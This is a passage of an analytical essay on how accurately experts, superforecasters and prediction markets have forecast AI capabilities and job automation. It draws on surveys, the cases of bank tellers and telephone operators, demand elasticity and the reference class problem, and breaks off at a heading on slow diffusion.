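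AI Impacts thought that asking respondents for a probability consistently produced later forecasts than asking them for a year. Levermore checked ten of the 32 tasks and found later forecasts for only five, with three the same and two earlier. But the effect persisted for the main question in 2023, when the forecasts of respondents asked for a year reached even odds at 17 years, while the answers of those asked for a probability implied 34 years.

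Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much larger difference. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these combined forecasts for the 2016 survey and for two near-repeats in 2022 and 2023:

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds that machines can do all tasks | Even odds that machines can do all occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
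| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But it was 77 years later in the 2016 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey. Different people answered the two questions, so hardly anyone had a chance to notice the contradiction.

Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before estimating when all occupations could be automated, respondents had to give estimates for the four specific occupations and then name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case probably made complete automation seem further away. In 2023 they most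 often named jobs in computing and mathematics, two of the areas where AI has since advanced fastest.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander suggests a simpler explanation, that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects. Many of them worked on narrow problems such as computer vision. The 2023 survey provides some support for his explanation, as fewer than 8 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would be able to do every task.

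Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave even odds that machines would be able to do all tasks within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave the same odds for 74 years. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. Any single date from these surveys therefore averages the views of people who disagree a great deal, and it would change if the mix of respondents or the question changed.

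### What changed in 2022 and 2023

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do all tasks moved by one year. Between June 2022 and October 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for individual tasks moved by an average of only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and 15 of them still had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

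These later dates are odd because AI could already do some of the tasks. Grace and her colleagues kept every task from the 2016 list so that the surveys would be comparable. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the median respondent expected AI to be good enough for the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents also expected AI to sort unfamiliar images and write simple Python programs in 2025, though Alexander judged that it had done both in 2021.

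Perhaps respondents assumed they wouldn't be asked about something AI could already do, and so took the question to mean something harder. Alexander tested this with five tasks that he and two other judges thought ChatGPT was the first to achieve. ChatGPT came out within four months of the end of the 2022 survey, so AI could not yet do these tasks when respondents answered. They had expected the tasks to take between four and ten years.

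Alexander had been impressed by the 2016 survey, in which he counted six forecasts as too early and six as too late. In the 2022 survey he counted nine as too late and none as too early. The 2022 count is much weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because he was writing in June 2023 and the earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early.

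His stronger finding is that respondents had given eight of the nine events less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon. If their probabilities had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 tasks should have happened that early. Excluding the three that AI had clearly done before the survey still leaves at least five. Most of these came from the same product, though, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

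Alexander suspects that respondents answer partly by habit, saying a few years for a problem that sounds moderately hard and several decades for one that sounds very hard, whatever the date of the survey. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the six years expected if everyone answered only by habit and the zero expected if everyone had a fixed date in mind. The habit would also explain why the 2016 forecasts looked so good, since "about six years" happened to be the right answer for many language tasks in 2016 but was the wrong answer to the same questions in 2022.

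Grace and her colleagues are not much more confident in their respondents than Alexander is. They cite the disagreement between respondents and the effects of question wording as signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an informed guess.

### Experts and the public

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) found that people who work on AI do not overestimate it. In early 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, asked three groups which of the 70 occupations labelled by Frey and Osborne's experts were at risk of automation in the next two decades. He also asked when there would be even odds that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

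| Group | People who classified the occupations | Average number at risk, out of 70 | Even odds for most professions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Readers of a news website | 473 | 36.5 | 2039 |

Frey and Osborne's group had labelled 37 occupations as automatable, almost exactly the readers' average. Walsh concluded that the public might need to lower its expectations and that society would have more time to adapt than people feared.

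The readers were not a random sample of the public. Of them, 85 percent had a degree, and they had just read an article about a program beating top poker players, which also described the Frey and Osborne study. The two decades end in 2037, so nobody can yet say which group's forecasts for the occupations were more accurate.

However, AI researchers' forecasts of when most professions will be automated have since moved closer to the readers' forecasts. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a much harder test than Walsh's, but their date was 14 years earlier than the one his AI experts had given. Walsh's advice to lower expectations now looks premature, at least for work done on a computer.

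Surveys can also give earlier dates because of who answers them. Walsh points out that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 had a median of 2040 for the same question. Its largest group of respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and this group was more eager to answer and more optimistic than the rest.

### Forecasters with track records

People who are good at forecasting might do better than AI researchers, who know the technology but may not know how to forecast. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament about threats to humanity, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, and others were experts in AI, climate, biology or nuclear weapons. By mid-2025,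 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
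| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Both are terrible and close to the 0.85 that Paul Christiano's 8 percent forecast received on a similar question. As in Steinhardt's contest, the misses were not independent.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts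 more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the medians did not beat predicting that trends would continue.

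Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument, with rewards for being persuasive, hardly changed either side's views about long-term threats. The short-term results don't show which side is right, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the future was.

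#### Metaculus on automation at work

Hardly any of these questions concern whether employers use the machines. One that comes closer is on Metaculus, where the user casens asked in January 2021 how much the average degree of automation in key US professions would change from December 2020 to several later dates, the last being the end of 2029. Forecasting closed in April 2025.

One of the dates in Metaculus' *How much will the average degree of automation change* has resolved, with a change of 1.31 on a scale from −15 to 25. The community median for that date was 1.695, and the middle half of the forecast ran from about −1.0 to 4.7. The forecasters expected slightly too much automation, but their median was closer than a prediction of no change. They were also very unsure, with more than a quarter of their probability on a decrease, so this is a very different kind of error from the one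 on the Olympiad.

Metaculus's wider record on AI is decent but not outstanding. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions. The community easily beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before, but its lead was smaller on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may have been harder, or the site's users may know less about AI than about other subjects.

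### Who was too early and who was too late

Superforecasters' predictions for language and mathematics were too late by the widest margin, and AI researchers' predictions were also too late. For physical work, the researchers' dates have been too early or are likely to be. Researchers who were asked in 2016 to name a year gave truck driving a 50% chance of being fully automatable by 2026, and it was not. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition about 25 years after truck driving became automatable, but AI did so first.

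These errors partly cancel out when averaged over all 32 tasks, so the 2016 survey can look accurate overall and still mislead someone choosing between two careers. The same caution applies to the surveys' dates for when machines could do all tasks and all occupations, because those dates depend on the work that is hardest to automate, and the researchers were not good at predicting which work that would be.

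## Why a machine that can do the work may not shrink the profession

A forecaster can correctly predict what a machine will do and still misjudge how many people will have jobs. Radiologists, paralegals and accountants all grew in number while software took over parts of their work. Failed forecasts of job losses have five likely explanations, and each shows up differently in the data.

### Diagnosing a missed forecast

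If a machine does its task well in daily use but the workers are still busy, the forecaster probably mistook one task for the whole job. Diagnosis takes up about a third of a radiologist's time, so even perfect diagnostic software would save only about a third of the labour. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) explain that when a machine takes over a few tasks, workers spend more time on the others, which reduces the fall in demand for labour and can reverse it. Demand falls sharply only when the machine takes over nearly all the tasks.

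Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. According to Time, James Bessen, who studies technology and work at Boston University, found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But an occupation that lost 95 percent of its jobs would not count as having disappeared, so his count understates the harm automation did.

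A machine may also do well in tests but badly when ordinary staff use it on ordinary cases, as Andrew Ng described for X-ray programs at an older hospital down the street. The first cash machines tended to swallow cards and pay out the wrong amounts, according to Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. In such cases, the claim that the machine could do the work was wrong, at least at first. But this explanation is also an easy excuse for a missed forecast, so it needs support from measurements of actual use.

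Sometimes the machine works but the law, or whoever pays for the work, requires a person. Comparing places with different rules can test this. If the same software works alone in one country and only under supervision in another, the rules are probably limiting its use. A forecast that fails for this reason may come true soon after the rules change. Liability is harder to remove. As Gans points out, insurers' reluctance to cover automated diagnosis reflects a real risk, which would remain even if a regulation were repealed.

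If employers do use the machine and the number of jobs still grows, the machine may have lowered the price of the work and so raised demand for it. The additional work then takes more labour than the machine saves on the existing work.

Finally, the tasks left to people may become more valuable. When this happens, duties change and pay rises, but the change in duties is the better evidence because a shortage of workers can also raise pay. As power looms did more of the weaving in the nineteenth century, weavers' remaining skills, such as keeping several looms running at once, became worth more. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, notes that weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers.

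### How much must demand grow?

Whether extra demand saves jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose a machine reduces the labour needed for each unit of work by a share *s*, the price falls by the same share, and the elasticity is *e*. Customers then buy (1 − *s*)^(−*e*) times as much as before. Each unit takes only 1 − *s* times as much labour, so the new headcount, as a multiple of the old one, is:

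(1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

| Labour saved per unit | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −16% | no change | +20% |
| 90% | −68% | no change | +216% |

In a competitive industry, labour-saving technology increases jobs if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and decreases them if it is below 1, as Bessen (2019) derives in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. Saving more labour makes the change in jobs larger but does not reverse it.

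The formula assumes that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, that wages, customers' incomes and quality stay the same, and that the elasticity does not change as the price falls. It also assumes that labour is the only cost, which is rarely true. If wages make up half the price and other costs stay the same, saving 30 percent of the labour lowers the price by only 15 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy about 28 percent more, and headcount falls by 11 percent instead of rising by 20 percent. The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to keep headcount from falling.

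Demand can be very elastic. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much labour. If lower prices caused all the extra consumption, the elasticity was about 1.35. The true figure was probably lower, because population and incomes were also growing.

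Employment did not stay that high. Bessen argues that when cloth is expensive, people buy only the clothes they need most. As the price falls, they can afford new uses for cloth, such as curtains, but once they have most of the cloth they want, further price cuts add little to demand. Employment therefore rises at first and later falls, even if the technology improves at a constant rate, so a profession that grew through one round of automation can shrink in the next. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of that decline.

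The formula fails when no human task is left (*s* = 1). It then gives no jobs if the elasticity is below 1 and infinitely many if it is above 1. The second result is absurd, because machines would do all the work, however much customers wanted. Bessen's model explicitly leaves out complete automation. The formula is also unreliable when automation is nearly complete. If a machine saved 99.9 percent of the labour and the elasticity stayed at 1.5, headcount would rise about 32-fold, but only if customers bought more than 30,000 times as much.

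### Bank tellers

The first automated teller machine (ATM) in an American bank opened on Long Island in 1969, according to Conversable Economist (2015). Four years later the New York Times predicted that ATMs would replace up to 75 percent of tellers, according to MX (2020), a banking software company's blog. Bankers were also talking about a "checkless society". The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago reported in *Electronic Funds Transfer* (1980) that such forecasts had been premature, since Americans were writing more cheques than ever.

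Oks reports that a transaction cost a bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller, so banks had good reason to buy the machines. But after Citibank spent $50 million on ATMs in 1977, most customers at one branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller. ATMs spread anyway, and the United States had about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. As they spread in the 1980s, many people assumed that tellers would soon be obsolete, according to Fortune (2026).

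The number of tellers grew for about forty years after the first ATM. In the table, the 1970 figure comes from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the 1985 and 2002 figures from the blog Econlife, and the rest from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The earlier counts may use slightly different definitions from the later ones.

| Year | Tellers in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| 1970 | just under 300,000 |
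| 1985 | 500,000 |
| 2002 | 527,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2016 | 502,700 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |

Bessen gives two reasons for the growth. ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services.

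The first reason explains less than people usually think. Each urban branch had thirteen-twentieths as many tellers as before, and there were 1.43 times as many branches. On these figures, the new branches made up for most of the lost jobs, but the total number of tellers in urban branches still fell by about 7 percent. Banks would also have opened some of those branches without any ATMs, because many states were relaxing their limits on new branches at the time, as Conversable Economist points out. Even on the generous assumption that the cost of a branch fell in proportion to the tellers it saved, the elasticity would be only about 0.8. The ATM by itself therefore probably left slightly fewer tellers than there would otherwise have been, although tellers are the standard example of automation creating jobs through demand.

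Some evidence goes against the second reason too, at least in later years. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* looked at advertisements for newer teller jobs that involve more than handling cash. These jobs paid nearly $70,000 a year when they first appeared in the early 2010s and now pay around $52,000.

#### The decline after 2010

When Bessen published his account in 2015, the number of tellers had already started to fall. By 2025 it was 39 percent lower than in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics twice underestimated the decline. Its 2012 edition of *Tellers* projected growth of 1 percent from 2010 to 2020, even though the Bureau expected online and mobile banking to reduce branch visits. The Bureau later projected a fall of 8 percent between 2016 and 2026, but by 2025 the number had already fallen by about a third. The current edition of *Tellers* projects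 a further fall of 13 percent by 2035.

Oks blames the smartphone for the decline in teller jobs. The ATM took over some of what tellers did inside a branch, but banking apps removed most reasons to visit one. The timing fits, because ATMs were already everywhere by 2010 and the financial crisis had hardly changed the number of tellers. The number of branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent, mostly in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first. Smartphones were probably the main cause, but not the only one. The Bureau noted in 2012 that some areas already had more than enough banks, and the pandemic sped up the decline.

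Politicians have drawn opposite lessons from bank tellers. In 2011, after four decades of growth in the number of tellers, President Obama cited ATMs as an example of machines that let businesses manage with fewer workers. Vice President Vance more recently said that there are more tellers today than when the ATM was created. Oks calls this false, but his figures cover only full-time tellers. The total number of tellers in 2025 was still slightly higher than in 1970, so Vance may be right, though the decline since 2010 matters more to someone choosing a career. The forecast that ATMs would replace up to 75 percent of tellers has not come true in more than half a century, even if ATMs caused every job loss since 2010.

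### Telephone operators

The number of telephone operators also grew for decades after a machine could do their main task, but then the occupation almost vanished. Operators connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. The first commercial exchange that did this automatically opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892 (Price 2019, *Goodbye, Operator*). AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began installing dial telephones only in 1919 and did not finish until 1978.

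Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that AT&T took so long to automate its switchboards because it had built its whole business around operators. Pricing, billing, equipment and customer service all depended on how calls were connected, so the company had to change them too. The machines also paid off only in large markets at first. With *n* customers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so manual exchanges were very complicated in big cities but not in small towns.

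Meanwhile, demand for telephone calls grew. Telephone companies employed about 178,000 operators in 1920 and 342,000 in 1950, although 60 percent of AT&T's telephones already had dials by 1940. About a million more people worked at private switchboards in offices, hotels and elsewhere, according to Conversable Economist (2020). But local calls that customers dialled themselves needed no operator, so growth in those calls could not create operator jobs. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, until machines took over most of that work too. Telephone companies had fewer than 250,000 operators in 1960 and 40,000 in 1984. By May 2023 the telecommunications industry had 550, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* (2023).

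Forecasters erred in both directions about telephone operators. In 1940 a congressional hearing was told that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", which was more than three decades too early. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline in operators' jobs might be nearly over, because "in the foreseeable future no machines will be devised" that could handle everything operators still did, such as credit card and conference calls. The next year AT&T installed its first permanent electronic switching system. Baker was right that operators still had valuable tasks, but she assumed that machines would not become able to do them.

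AT&T's own forecast was much better. In the 1910s it projected that automatic switching would eliminate as many as 70 to 80 percent of operators' jobs in big cities. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), Feigenbaum and Gross measured what happened in smaller cities, which usually changed to dial telephones all at once. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. AT&T had the advantage of predicting the effect of a machine it would install itself, on a task it understood well.

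### Will there always be new tasks?

Economists such as David Autor expect new tasks to keep appearing as machines take over old ones. Farming employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, and most of the people who would once have farmed found other work. In a 2024 paper, Autor and three colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

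Telephone operators provide more direct evidence, because Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had changed to dial telephones with similar cities that had not. Although thousands of entry-level jobs disappeared, young women in the affected cities were as likely to be employed as those elsewhere. More of them became secretaries, typists or restaurant workers, and according to a later version of the paper, some of the growth was in new categories of work. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places the Depression had hit hard. But women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years after the change, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

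The main objection is that these machines could each do only a narrow range of tasks. An automatic telephone exchange could connect calls but could not type a letter, so a woman who would have become an operator could become a typist instead. AI that could learn any task a person can learn could also do the new tasks, perhaps before displaced workers had retrained for them. Today's AI cannot do every task, but the same language models already translate, write software and prove theorems.

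People have also been poor at predicting which tasks machines would leave to them. Baker's list of difficult calls is one example. In the article that made the example of bank tellers famous, Bessen wrote that computers lacked the bedside manner to guide patients through hard choices, and that computer scientists did not expect this to change soon. Eight years later, health professionals rated a chatbot's written answers to patients empathetic far more often than physicians' answers, though writing is only part of bedside manner.

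A common reply is that people could still find work even if AI were better at everything, because as long as computing power is limited, its owners will use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Oks argues similarly that people keep their jobs as long as they and AI together produce more than AI alone, and expects the many obstacles inside real organisations to keep that true for some time. But this argument is about employment, not pay. If a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person more than that to do the same work, and the price of computing may keep falling.

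Autor's evidence is strong for machines that leave people some work they can do better or more cheaply than the machine, as nearly every machine so far has, but it is of little use for predicting the effects of a machine that leaves no such work. The fall in employment among young programmers could be an early sign that such machines are arriving, but other causes, including interest rates, may explain much of it.

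Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect the older pattern to hold for a few years and then weaken. Their median forecast is that total US employment will rise by 1 percent by 2027, then be 0.5 percent lower by 2030 and 4 percent lower by 2035. One forecaster expects new jobs, higher demand and tasks that still need a person to limit the losses until 2030, but thinks AI will have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh all three. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by 3 percent between 2025 and 2035, which would mean roughly 12 million more jobs in 2035 than the Metaculus median.

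## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Current forecasts of transformative AI range from next year to the second half of the century. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they are also predicting the dates of different events, as people did when they forecast the end of radiology or truck driving.

### What the current forecasts are about

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. It defines this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive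 tasks before 2028. The 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a different milestone. The milestone is a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the panel said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

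Those dates assume that the event happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the date for even odds is later. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent, because 62.5 percent of 80 percent is 50 percent. The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2065 for 75 percent, so a straight line between them puts overall even odds at about 2057.

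The panel's question also resolves by a vote, because the AI counts as existing once more than half the panellists agree that it does. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2035 but the panel to argue about it until 2040 should answer 2040. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* made a related complaint about another of the panel's questions. Panellists had to predict what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid progress" scenario, which differs from the chance of rapid progress.

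| Forecaster | Event | Kind of claim | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Capability, in one profession | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Capability, at a limited price | 2050, if before 2100 |
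| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | US employment is 4% below its 2025 level | Employment | 2035 |

The number of radiologists is quite relevant to the last row but almost irrelevant to the first, which is much more like a forecast that AI will prove theorems. The two definitions of transformative AI differ in the same way, since Karnofsky's wage test is about capability and the productivity test is about use.

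The forecasts also drew on different evidence. The panel answered in April and May 2026, while Lifland and colleagues were mainly reacting to a later report by METR. In that report, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Other people read the METR report and changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. Tadepalli also doubts researchers' reports of their own productivity, because if AI made each of them seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer firing 98 percent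 of its researchers to giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up about 40 percent of headcount rather than go back to an older model. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, though this figure understates AI's total effect because researchers would still have had the older model.

Tadepalli's more important objection is that the METR report covers only AI research. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that the resulting systems will quickly master work where data are harder to collect.

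### The argument from past misses

Experts have often predicted that machines would soon take over some kind of work, and they were usually wrong. Many people think the experts who now expect transformative AI soon are making the same kind of prediction, and conclude that they are probably wrong too.

Most forecasts about physicians and drivers gave dates that were too early, as did most forecasts that a profession would shrink. But recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do with text, code and mathematics mostly gave dates that were too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months"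 to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Claude helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November. If the chance was the same every year, the panel's 60 percent over 15 years implies only about 6 percent in the first year, although the forecast's Brier score of 0.16 looks respectable.

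The same panel gives 2050 for the broader milestone. Its members also expected slow progress on METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Neither result is strong evidence about when AI will handle the last and hardest office jobs, which the panel's definition requires.

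Whether today's forecasts of transformative AI belong with the past forecasts that failed depends on which past forecasts we compare them with, and philosophers have found no general rule for choosing.

### The reference class problem

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek discusses events that belong to several classes with different frequencies. An old example is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. An insurer could estimate his chance of living to 61 from Englishmen of his age or from people with tuberculosis, and would get very different answers. Hájek argues that a probability is always relative to some condition, so the man has no single correct chance of survival. He concedes that the insurer must still decide which figure to act on.

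*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for one individual. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them give accurate predictions. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a grouping that way.

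At least three classes are plausible:

- **Experts who said "soon".** This class includes Simon's forecast of 1965, Hinton's of 2016 and Zimmer's about Lyft, and most of its members came too early. It is fair to use, because anyone can see in advance that a forecast says "soon", but only if it also includes the ones that came true or nearly did, such as Khosla's about medical opinions by phone.
- **Forecasts of AI's abilities.** Steinhardt's contest and the surveys of researchers belong here. The errors go in both directions, and the largest recent ones were too late.
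- **The automation of whole occupations.** Automation has almost never eliminated one completely, as Bessen found. On that record, the end of any given occupation within a decade is very unlikely.

A common rule for choosing a reference class is to use the narrowest one with reliable statistics. Here that class is forecasts that AI would be able to do everything people can do, and every such forecast whose date has passed has failed. But the class could not have contained a success, because if one of those forecasts had come true, nobody would still be forecasting the event. The record would therefore look the same whether transformative AI was about to arrive or was still a century away.

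#### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such forecasts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched literature dating back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI that could think about as well as a person. Armstrong and Sotala converted each of these 95 into a single median date and compared them.

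The AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied contradicted each other widely. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, and current predictions looked much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it. They thought the subject was unsuited to expert judgement.

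Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, rests on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column about how each person had arrived at the prediction. The mistake does not affect the wide disagreement among the predicted dates.

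The habit of saying "in about 20 years" is good evidence that many forecasters were guessing, but it doesn't help much in predicting when AI will arrive, because a guess that never changes will eventually be right. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting 2025 to 2035, a range that includes the dates the AI Futures Project now gives.

#### The argument over the "outside view"

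Psychologists use the term "outside view" for a prediction based on similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. It works well for students estimating when they will finish an essay, because they have finished many essays before, usually later than they expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on LessWrong in 2010 that people were using the phrase "outside view", which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases, to end discussions about AI. One person picks a class of past cases, says it settles the matter and dismisses any detail as special pleading, and the other person does the same with a different class. Yudkowsky accepted the method when a new case resembles the past cases about as closely as they resemble each other, but he did not think AI met that condition.

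Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view." He listed many things people used it to mean, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting any conclusion that sounds strange. Research on forecasting supports using well-chosen classes of past cases, but people were citing that research to justify the other methods too.

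Armstrong and Sotala illustrate Yudkowsky's complaint well, perhaps unintentionally. Their example of an outside view is Ray Kurzweil's argument that AI will grow exponentially because many measures of computing have. This argument uses past cases to predict that AI will come *early*.

Yudkowsky was right that the choice of reference class can determine the forecast. But a forecaster who uses no reference class has only an argument from present technology, and such an argument can be persuasive and still wrong, as Levy and Murnane's was about computers making left turns in traffic. A sensible compromise is to calculate the forecast under two or three reference classes and see how much the results differ.

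### Does generality make this time different?

The objection to Autor's evidence on new tasks applies here too. If AI can learn any job, the record of machines that each did a narrow range of work is a poor guide to AI's effects on jobs.

Sceptics reply that people have claimed generality before. Simon wrote of "any work a man can do", and in the 1950s he had helped to create a program called the General Problem Solver. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, had proposed that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues used the conference as the first of their five case studies of famous predictions.

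This is a strong reply to anyone who merely says that the next system will be general, but a weaker one to evidence that a system already is, to some degree. The General Problem Solver handled logic and puzzles after someone had carefully restated them for it. Today one language model can translate a contract, write software, diagnose a patient from a written history and prove a new theorem without anyone redesigning it for each task, and no system in 1965 had a comparable range.

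But the same models cannot drive a truck or fit a carpet, and the best of them still scored below specialists on hard radiology cases. Their generality is therefore a good reason to discount the record for forecasts about work done at a computer, but for physical jobs, which pay a large part of the world's wages, the record of premature forecasts still seems a fair guide.

### The case for slow diffusion

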